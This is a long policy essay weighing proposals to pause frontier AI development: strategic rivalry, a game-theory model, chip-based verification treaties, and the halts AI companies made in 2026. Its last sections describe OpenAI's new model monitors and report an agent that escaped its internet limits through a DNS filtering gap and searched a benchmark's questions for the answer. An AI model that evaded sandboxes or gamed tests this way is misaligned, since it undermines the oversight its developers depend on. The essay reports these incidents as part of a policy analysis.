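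Researchers would have plenty to investigate during a pause. The METR and Redwood researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would need much more, including the ability to rerun the models, question staff and remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This work takes months and does not require a more powerful model.

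Time does not help, though, if nobody acts on what they learn. OpenAI, for example, had two weeks between the June alarm and the peak of the attack. Some failures may appear only in models that do not exist yet, so a long halt could bring diminishing returns. Even supporters of a long slowdown expect some danger to remain. Rodriguez and Cox discuss "Plan A", an international slowdown under which AI development would pause in the mid-2030s at a level above top human experts. One of its proponents still sees a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe if the world follows it.

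Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits would then add at most 84 days. Six of the 60-to-90-day waits that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, which reaches the lower end of his "year or two", but only if the new models would otherwise have done nearly all the research.

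### Rivals would continue

The most common objection is that a country that stopped would lose its lead to one that did not. Brookings, a Washington think tank, replied to the 2023 letter with *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, which pointed out that an American moratorium would not apply abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge to China.

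Statements by Chinese officials and advisers give him some support. The foreign ministry said that month that Beijing saw no reason for a pause, according to the Russian news report *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026). At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) see the whole American debate as an attempt to contain China. That suspicion would make it harder for the United States to persuade China to join a pause.

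Yet they are open to some safety measures. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, a concern close to Amodei's. Another adviser, Gong Ke, wants the law to require companies to report incidents, and the panellists saw room to work with Washington on safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

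Another reply is that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, so a US slowdown would leave Chinese labs with less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely. Chinese labs learn from techniques that US labs have already proven, and they use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computation or on automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, and that longer delays before release might widen it.

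ChinaTalk analyses pacing, however, and its conclusion does not apply to an open-ended halt. If American labs stood still and Chinese labs kept their present speed, the Chinese labs would catch up in 6 to 7 months. At half that speed, they would take 12 to 14 months. A six-month pause might therefore end before China caught up, but an indefinite one would require either China's participation or the kind of export controls Amodei wants, strong enough to hold China back.

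Rivalry between American companies is a separate problem with an easier solution. A company that stops alone loses customers, investors and researchers to the others. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares this to the pressure from Airbus that led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has said that the company may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar ones. A law that applied to every American company at once would remove that excuse.

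### Progress could jump when the pause ends

During a halt in training, companies could keep buying chips and researchers could keep developing ideas. When the halt ended, developers could use everything they had accumulated in one enormous training run. People call this unused capacity an overhang.

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grows 4 to 5 times a year, and that better algorithms add another factor of 3. Together, these raise the "effective computation" behind the best model roughly 13.5-fold each year (4.5 × 3). If a pause stopped only training for a year, a developer could in principle make that whole jump in a single step afterward. The field would then be where it would have been without the pause, but it would have skipped the intermediate models in which people might have noticed something going wrong.

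That is an upper limit. Many ideas can only be shown to work in large training runs, which the halt would forbid, so algorithms would improve more slowly too. Companies would presumably buy fewer chips if they could not train on them, although they would still want some to serve customers. A regulator could also let capability rise in stages after the halt, with tests at each stage.

A halt that covers the supply of chips leaves a much smaller overhang. If the computation available to developers stayed fixed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, progress that would have taken 5 years would take about 12:

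5 × ln 13.5 / ln 3 ≈ 11.8 years

Sanders's data centre bill comes closer to this than his bill with Casar does, but training could continue, so capability would keep rising. A government that wanted to stop development and keep the overhang small would have to restrict training and chips together.

The same arithmetic offers some comfort to anyone worried about losing the lead. At these rates, a company that gave up half its computation would fall back only about 3 months, because each step in capability takes several times more computation than the last.

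### The benefits would come later

Brookings listed drug development, medical diagnosis, climate modelling, education and access to legal services among the things a moratorium would delay. Delay matters personally to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Irreversible harm is an argument against a pause as well as for one, because people could die waiting for treatments that the pause delayed.

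Pause advocates reply that people could still use the existing models. 80,000 Hours argues that businesses and scientists have barely begun to do so, and Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. Using existing models would reduce the harm of a pause but not eliminate it, because if better models would find cures sooner, people would die during the pause whom those cures could have saved.

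About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, which is a very generous assumption, and a one-year pause would delay this by exactly a year, then the pause would lead to 30 million deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, that equals a 0.4 percentage point change in the chance of human extinction, counting only people alive today. On these crude numbers, whether to favour the pause depends on whether a year of safety work would cut the chance of extinction by more than that. The strength of the objection therefore depends mostly on whether people can use the time.

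### Nobody would agree on what comes next

Brookings also predicted that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, people would argue over whether to extend, lift or replace it, while companies would be unable to plan their hiring or investment. The 2023 letter was especially vulnerable to this criticism because it set no exit conditions. With a condition as loose as "broad scientific consensus", people would mostly argue about whether it had been met instead.

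Some of Brookings's remaining points have held up better than others. It said that no government body had clear authority to stop the training of large models. A new statute could settle that, at least until companies challenged it under the First Amendment, which Brookings thought might protect a right to train on lawfully obtained data. Its worry about where to draw the line remains. Its claim that violations would be nearly impossible to detect is harder to judge, because it depends on how many chips a violator would need.

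Brookings also noted that the US government lacked the people and technical means to check compliance. This is as much a reason to hire such people as it is a reason to oppose the moratorium.

### The leading companies would gain

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by stoking fear, and said this was hurting start-ups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar charge after Amodei's November essay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams lets them write the rules and keep competitors out. He added that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI but none to aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

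Critics who want more regulation have also called the proposals self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. He expects embedded evaluators either to take jobs at the companies they inspect or to be outmatched by them, and compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that the call may be an attempt to head off government regulation.

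We can't judge whether a company's warnings are true from its motives, but those motives do affect who should write the rules. Karpf and Sacks are both suspicious of companies' motives, but Karpf wants government enforcement with real penalties, while Sacks wanted fewer rules.

The charge also fits a complicated testing regime better than a full pause. Complicated testing favours firms with large compliance departments, although Amodei would apply his testing rules only to companies at or near the frontier. A full pause would hurt the leading companies more, because they have the most to lose from a ban on new models. But they would also keep the best models on the market and be safe from any challenger that needed a large training run to catch up. That protection might not satisfy investors who had paid for rapid growth.

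### Amodei's case against a full stop

Amodei argues that a pause is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The reasons about China and the benefits, already weighed, don't rule out a short pause or a joint one. The remaining reason is the belief that companies can build AI safely. thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this without explaining it and gives no reason to think Anthropic would notice in time if it were wrong. The complaint seems fair. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. A promise to stop therefore depends on the quality of the tests that would trigger it.

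Amodei's argument for slowing AI development now also weakens his case against pausing it. If researchers still have so much to learn from current models, they could spend a year studying them without any new ones. He could answer that safety research needs a steady supply of slightly better models to stay relevant. That is probably his best argument for slowing down rather than stopping, though he does not make it in those terms.

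To call a pause infeasible is to make a claim about what governments would do. Sometimes the claim is only that a pause lacks the votes in Washington. The deeper claim is that a rational country would race to develop advanced AI whatever its rival did, and game theory can be used to test that.

### When would two rivals both stop?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

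A country that wins safely scores 1. If the winner takes everything, a country that loses safely scores 0. A catastrophe costs both countries C, so each scores −C. With C = 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as victory is above it. A country's expected score is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where s is the chance that its own AI would be safe if it won, r is the same chance for its rival, and W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. Pausing makes s equal to 1. Racing lowers it to 0.85, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which Roussel and colleagues base on the expert surveys.

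Racing also makes victory more likely. Two equally capable countries that make the same choice each win half the time. If only one races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^((1 − s)/σ), where σ is the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. With σ = 0.1, the factor is about 4.5, so the country that races wins 82 per cent of the time.

Putting W = 1 and C = 1 into the formula gives these scores, with country A's first:

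| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| **A races** | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A does better by racing whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). The same holds for B, so both race and get 0.28, although both would have got 0.50 by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause have in mind.

The expected loss in the table is 15 per cent of C, the harm from a catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1. If C rises and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises in proportion.

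| C | Expected loss if both race | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 1.50 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

A country that races alone scores 0.69 − 0.12C, which falls below the 0.50 from a joint pause once C passes about 1.6, an expected loss of about 0.24. Above that point, neither country gains by cheating on a pause that the other is keeping. Pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only when C passes about 8.9, an expected loss of 1.33.

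When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, whether a country should pause depends on how sure it is that its rival will too. With C = 2 it should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent sure, but with C = 4 it needs to be only 31 per cent sure. The more both sides fear a catastrophe, the less certain they have to be about each other, and the less perfect their inspections need to be.

Anyone who believes in a 15 per cent chance of extinction would surely put C far above 8.9. On that view, even a country acting alone should stop, and the race continues because leaders do not believe the risk is that large. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing polls, the 2023 letter, the first AI safety summit and the new government safety institutes. But nearly all of their examples of government action date from 2023 and 2024, and Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry have since rejected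 a slowdown, so the evidence that leaders are approaching the threshold is weak.

The thresholds also vary considerably with the assumptions. The next table shows the thresholds for two equal countries, using the same formula and changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | A joint pause holds from C = | Pausing alone pays from C = |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Losing is less bad (W = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
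| More technological uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Pausing leaves a 5% risk | 2.7 | 13.8 |

In the 30 per cent row, the greater danger makes a joint pause more attractive but, oddly, not a pause by one country alone. This is because Roussel and colleagues use one number for both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a more reckless rival is also much faster, and a country that pauses alone hardly ever wins. In reality, a more dangerous approach need not be faster.

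The last row matters most for the wider argument. In the original model, a pause removes all the risk, which assumes that people use the time perfectly. If some risk remains, both thresholds rise. The model also assumes that one of the two countries still builds superintelligence, safely, after a joint pause. Each country has an even chance of being the one that does, which is where the 0.50 comes from. The result therefore applies better to a slow, careful race than to a permanent ban.

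A joint pause is harder to achieve when one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower keeps racing, because it has little chance of overtaking otherwise. Both countries pause only when C is above about 3.6. The American lead makes a short pause feasible for the United States, but it also gives China less reason to join.

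Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their model. The countries choose only once, though real governments could start with a short pause and watch what the other side does. The model includes only two countries, and adding more would probably make a pause harder. Neither country has a middle option, such as the pacing that Amodei wants or the "verified slowdown" over perhaps a decade described in Axios' *First look* (2026). The model refutes the claim that racing is always the rational choice. It does not establish whether Washington and Beijing are above the threshold, because that depends on what their leaders believe about a risk that nobody has measured.

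## Could a pause be verified and enforced?

Even if two governments both feared superintelligence, each would want proof that the other had paused development. A trained model can fit on one hard drive, but the chips that train it are much harder to hide. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argues that a pause is possible but has to target the chips, as the most detailed enforcement plans do.

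### Why the plans start with chips

Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips working together. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who helped write one of the plans below, told the science magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that comes to roughly 4 to 6 × 10^26 operations. According to Stratechery's *The Inference Shift*, developers put so many chips in one place because every chip has to share its results with all the others before the next step of training can begin.

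*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations and that a run 10,000 times larger is possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses, so nobody could build the facilities for it in secret.

Few companies can make the chips. Designers such as Nvidia and Google lay out the circuits with software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Factories print the circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Fithian and two Berkeley colleagues wrote in the Indian newspaper Mint that one such machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that ASML depends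 on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025).

Packaging plants then join the chips to stacks of very fast memory. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took about 90 per cent of the world's supply of both advanced packaging and this memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor output. Governments could therefore cut off AI chips by restricting packaging and memory, and leave most phone and laptop processors alone.

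All this weakens an objection Brookings raised in 2023, that a moratorium would rely on companies' own reports and that there was no easy way even to list the companies that would have to file them. Chip sales would identify most of those companies. Fithian adds that American businesses have a strong reason to declare expensive hardware, because they lose large tax savings if they don't. But governments will have this leverage only while production stays concentrated. China can already build the second-best kind of lithography machine, though Fithian thinks it is still far from having its own complete supply chain.

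### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They call the treaty's numbers their best guesses and concede that the political will to sign it does not exist yet.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. A technical body would coordinate the inspections and could refine the rules. Scher and colleagues think that a pause by these two countries alone would hold for perhaps a couple of years before a developer somewhere else caught up. They therefore propose trying to bring in every country, using access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions if needed. Countries that stayed out would get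 no AI chips or equipment to make them.

Members would then limit training by the number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Banned |
| Above 10^22, up to those limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods only |
| Up to 10^22 | Allowed without approval |

The top limit is a tenth of the threshold in Sanders and Casar's pause. It is also below the amount of computation used to train some models that were already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train another that large. The limit in the second row closes the gap that a limit on pretraining alone would leave. A further clause presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation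 is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent, which they might have to do under the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

Next, governments would have to find the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, company declarations, power consumption and tips from whistleblowers, and would track new chips as factories made them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not do much damage quickly. But it would pass 10^22 operations in 18 days, probably without inspectors ever finding out.

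At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting its project.

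In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) names two international deals as worth pursuing, the MIRI draft and Plan A, which comes from his own group, the AI Futures Project. He wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating, to gain time and to show China that it is serious.

### How a compute threshold erodes

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold allows more capable models every year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fall by a factor of *F* takes

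t = ln F / ln r

years. Scher and colleagues use r = 3, a long-run average. The real rate is very uncertain, and progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. The table therefore also includes two faster rates, as assumptions rather than measurements.

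| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a hundredfold fall | Time until 16 H100s could match today's 10^26 run within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |

Once the compute needed for a given capability has fallen a hundredfold, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. The MIRI draft permits runs of up to 10^24, so developers could reach today's frontier legally. The coalition could prevent this by lowering its limits every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller clusters. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the 16-chip limit would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years. After that, governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible. *Is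 a pause enforceable*, a forum post introducing a paper on verification, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which nobody can enforce the rules.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. Their ban would cover work that makes frontier models more capable or undermines the monitoring, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs the treaty allows, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

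*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors at monitored sites can't see research that a country conducts and uses in secret data centres. AI models that can do research make this problem worse because they need relatively few chips to run. Inspectors would have to monitor virtually every relevant cluster in the world to be confident that no such model was working on better algorithms.

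The erosion would probably slow during a real halt, when nobody could test ideas in large training runs. A limit on capability would not erode in this way. Pachocki proposed one on November 22, based partly on perplexity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. But inspectors would need access to the model to check compliance with such a limit, whereas they can count chips before training starts.

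### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Under this pause, factories would stop making AI chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead.

Today's AI chips can be used for both training and inference. Inference only requires passing text forward through the network, while training also requires working backwards from each error to calculate how much every parameter contributed to it. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations that only training requires. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and a co-author, told Nautilus that manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

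One version would build an approved model's parameters permanently into the chip's circuits. Such chips already exist, but customers have little reason to buy them while better models keep appearing. According to the Mint article, a pause would likely make them more attractive, since the model inside would stay current for years.

The choice of chip design matters because reinforcement learning uses inference to generate the model's repeated attempts at a task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the effects of the industry's shift towards inference depend on whether companies use the extra computation to serve customers or to train models. A developer with some training-capable chips to adjust the parameters could still use flexible inference chips to generate the attempts. A chip with fixed parameters would be much less useful, because the model changes after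 every round.

In the meantime, governments would register nearly all existing training-capable chips and verify that nobody was training models on them. Owners would phase these chips out as factories produced more inference-only ones. Under the proposal, some training-capable chips could remain in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use them for declared, open work.

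The authors think this could last ten years or more because a violation would have to be so large. To go well beyond Astra, a violator would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that those chips were serving customers. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. The plan assumes that China also wants a pause, provided it can verify the American one. If China refused, Fithian thinks other countries could slow its AI development a lot but would find it much harder to stop it.

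The ten-year figure depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient, as the authors acknowledge in Mint. If the computation needed kept falling threefold a year, it would fall 59,000-fold in a decade, and a job that takes 100,000 chips today would take two. For that job to still need 1,000 chips after ten years, efficiency could improve no more than about 1.6-fold a year. The controls they list cover chips, lithography machines and rare earths, but not research. A decade therefore looks plausible only if the shortage of training chips slows research sharply, or if nearly all the old chips are gone by the end. A pause of two or three years would leave much more room for error.

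Removing the old chips would also help with a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds in pauses that let computing power keep growing. In the paper's model, a follower starts six months behind a leader that has stopped. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats on the first day, but less than 6 if it waits two years, because by then it has many more chips. As the time to respond to cheating shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

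Gan assumed most of the inputs, including a doubling of computing power every six months, so the dates are not forecasts. The mechanism is still a good reason to worry about Plan A, which includes a five-year pause. Under a hardwired pause, the number of training-capable chips would shrink, removing much of the pressure.

### Telling inference from training

Both plans need a way to confirm that chips capable of training AI are not being used for it. An inspector could record what goes into a chip and what comes out, repeat a random sample of the work on a trusted machine, and compare the results. If they match, the chip did the work its owner declared. It might also have done other work, so inspectors have to account for the rest of its capacity.

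That part is unsolved. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three measures and asks for at least one of them:

- Proof of what the chip was doing with more than 95 per cent of its computation.
- Erasing the chip's memory every few minutes, so that a secret training run would keep losing its progress.
- Checking outputs so closely that less than 0.01 per cent of their capacity could carry hidden information.

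The author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this approach alone. The alternative, checking that each training run stays within an agreed limit, is arguably harder but would let some training continue. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests that the American government could begin by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, as a stopgap before moving to verified training.

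Governments that did not trust the technology would have to accept more intrusion. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks. Countries could let inspectors see everything that runs on their chips, or they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. Switching the chips off would be far easier to check, but it would end all the benefits of using existing models.

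Inspectors would need extensive access even if governments wanted only to prevent AI from doing AI research. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that they audit the jobs that use the most computation, limit how long agents work on their own, and stop AI systems from starting training runs. They would probably learn trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information.

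They also concede that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think an unchecked race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be accountable to nobody. They suggest narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards. Transparency would be difficult, since inspectors who published everything they found would help people evade them.

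Governments would need skilled staff to develop these methods and carry out the inspections. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes build this capacity together. If they wait until they have signed an agreement, they will start the hardest technical work just when they need the results.

### Missing chips, scattered chips and cost

Even a very good census would miss some chips. If there were 20 million in the world and inspectors found 99 per cent of them, the remaining 200,000 would be enough for two clusters the size of the one that trained Astra. Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips because the danger depends on how many chips remain unmonitored, however small their share of the total. But if the missing chips were scattered among thousands of owners, somebody would have to gather them into a cluster, power them and keep them running for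 months without anyone revealing it.

Someone evading a pause might try to train AI on chips scattered across many sites. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that distributed training, which links distant data centres to work as one, has improved rapidly since 2023. It helps where no single site has enough electricity, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. Scattered training would therefore be harder to spot from power use or satellite images, but missing chips would still show up in sales records. The MIRI draft also treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are.

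Enforcement gets harder the longer governments wait. *AI breakout time* argues that AI models already speed up the development of their successors, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous system will take less time than the fifth before it. A later pause therefore leaves less warning if somebody cheats. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must also control who runs it, which is one reason *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training, further training and inference as separate powers. Scher and colleagues considered a stronger plan in which governments would dismantle the chips and the factories. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but they chose the weaker version so that people could keep using today's AI.

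The industry would pay for much of this. Sixteen chips cost $500,000, so the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster cost about $3 billion, and a hardwired pause would retire them earlier than their owners had planned. Chip makers could keep part of the market by selling inference-only chips instead. In Mint, the three authors warn that frontier model developers could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them, but do not discuss who would compensate the owners of the old chips.

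## What happened when AI companies paused?

No law required any of the halts AI companies have announced so far. The companies chose what to stop, when to stop and when to start again. These halts are good evidence of what a developer can do when it wants to slow down, but much weaker evidence of what it would do if slowing down became expensive.

### The six months after the letter

A six-month pause beginning with the 2023 letter would have lasted until late September. No leading developer announced one. Google released its PaLM 2 model in May and said it was already training a successor, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company, xAI. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter.

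Google almost certainly spent part of the six months training the kind of system that the signatories had asked labs not to train. In December, it claimed that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Releases during the six months gave no sign of this training, because none of the released models clearly beat GPT-4.

### Promises to stop later

In September 2023, as the six months ran out, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025, OpenAI to "halt further development" and Meta to "stop development", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

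Under such a policy, a company tests a model against a capability threshold. If the model crosses it, the company checks its safeguards and stops if they aren't good enough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying a model with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier. If a model has Critical capability, meaning it could open new routes to severe harm, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

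The company carries out all of these steps itself, and it can rewrite the policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Under version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom meet this condition.

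A serious argument for the change comes from a commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), who uses rough numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60 per cent chance when a rival does, Anthropic makes the world less safe by dropping out. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none of them stops. The original promise was valuable mainly because it didn't depend on what rivals did.

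Sanders's office said in September 2026 that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to honour their promises. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had already stopped some training, partly because of its own Critical threshold.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' halts in 2026 varied a lot in what they covered.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
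| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and outside cyber evaluations | Other training | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | ChatGPT and the public programming interface | 6 to 11 days, ending October 1 |
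| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October release | Releases of other models | No end announced |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Pretraining of the next Claude model | Small-scale research | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of a new frontier model in capability research | Its use in safety and security research | 14 days per model, on trial |

### OpenAI's August halt

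OpenAI stopped work after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its Astra model might have Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), immediately after the breach the company stopped every job in its research clusters in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let some resume under tighter controls.

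OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and customer products continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later said it had restarted the large run on August 28. It began releasing Astra six days after the restart.

Engineers used the time to separate risky jobs from the internet and from one another, and to build a new monitoring system. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses a failure in June, when staff let the test continue after an alarm.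 OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 per cent to the computation used by the models being monitored.

The company said these measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it gave no figure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that it was urgent to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

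### The September pause and how it ended

On September 20 another OpenAI agent got past the limits on its internet access. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* describes a training task in which the agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but the queries failed. It inferred that the task might come from a public benchmark and searched a copy of the benchmark's questions for the answer. It also reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses.

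OpenAI stopped that training run. On September 25 it announced that it was also pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED, links the decision to a disclosure hours earlier about agents misbehaving on government websites. But OpenAI's own report gives the September 20 escape as the reason. ChatGPT and the public programming interface kept running, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (Qianlong, 2026).

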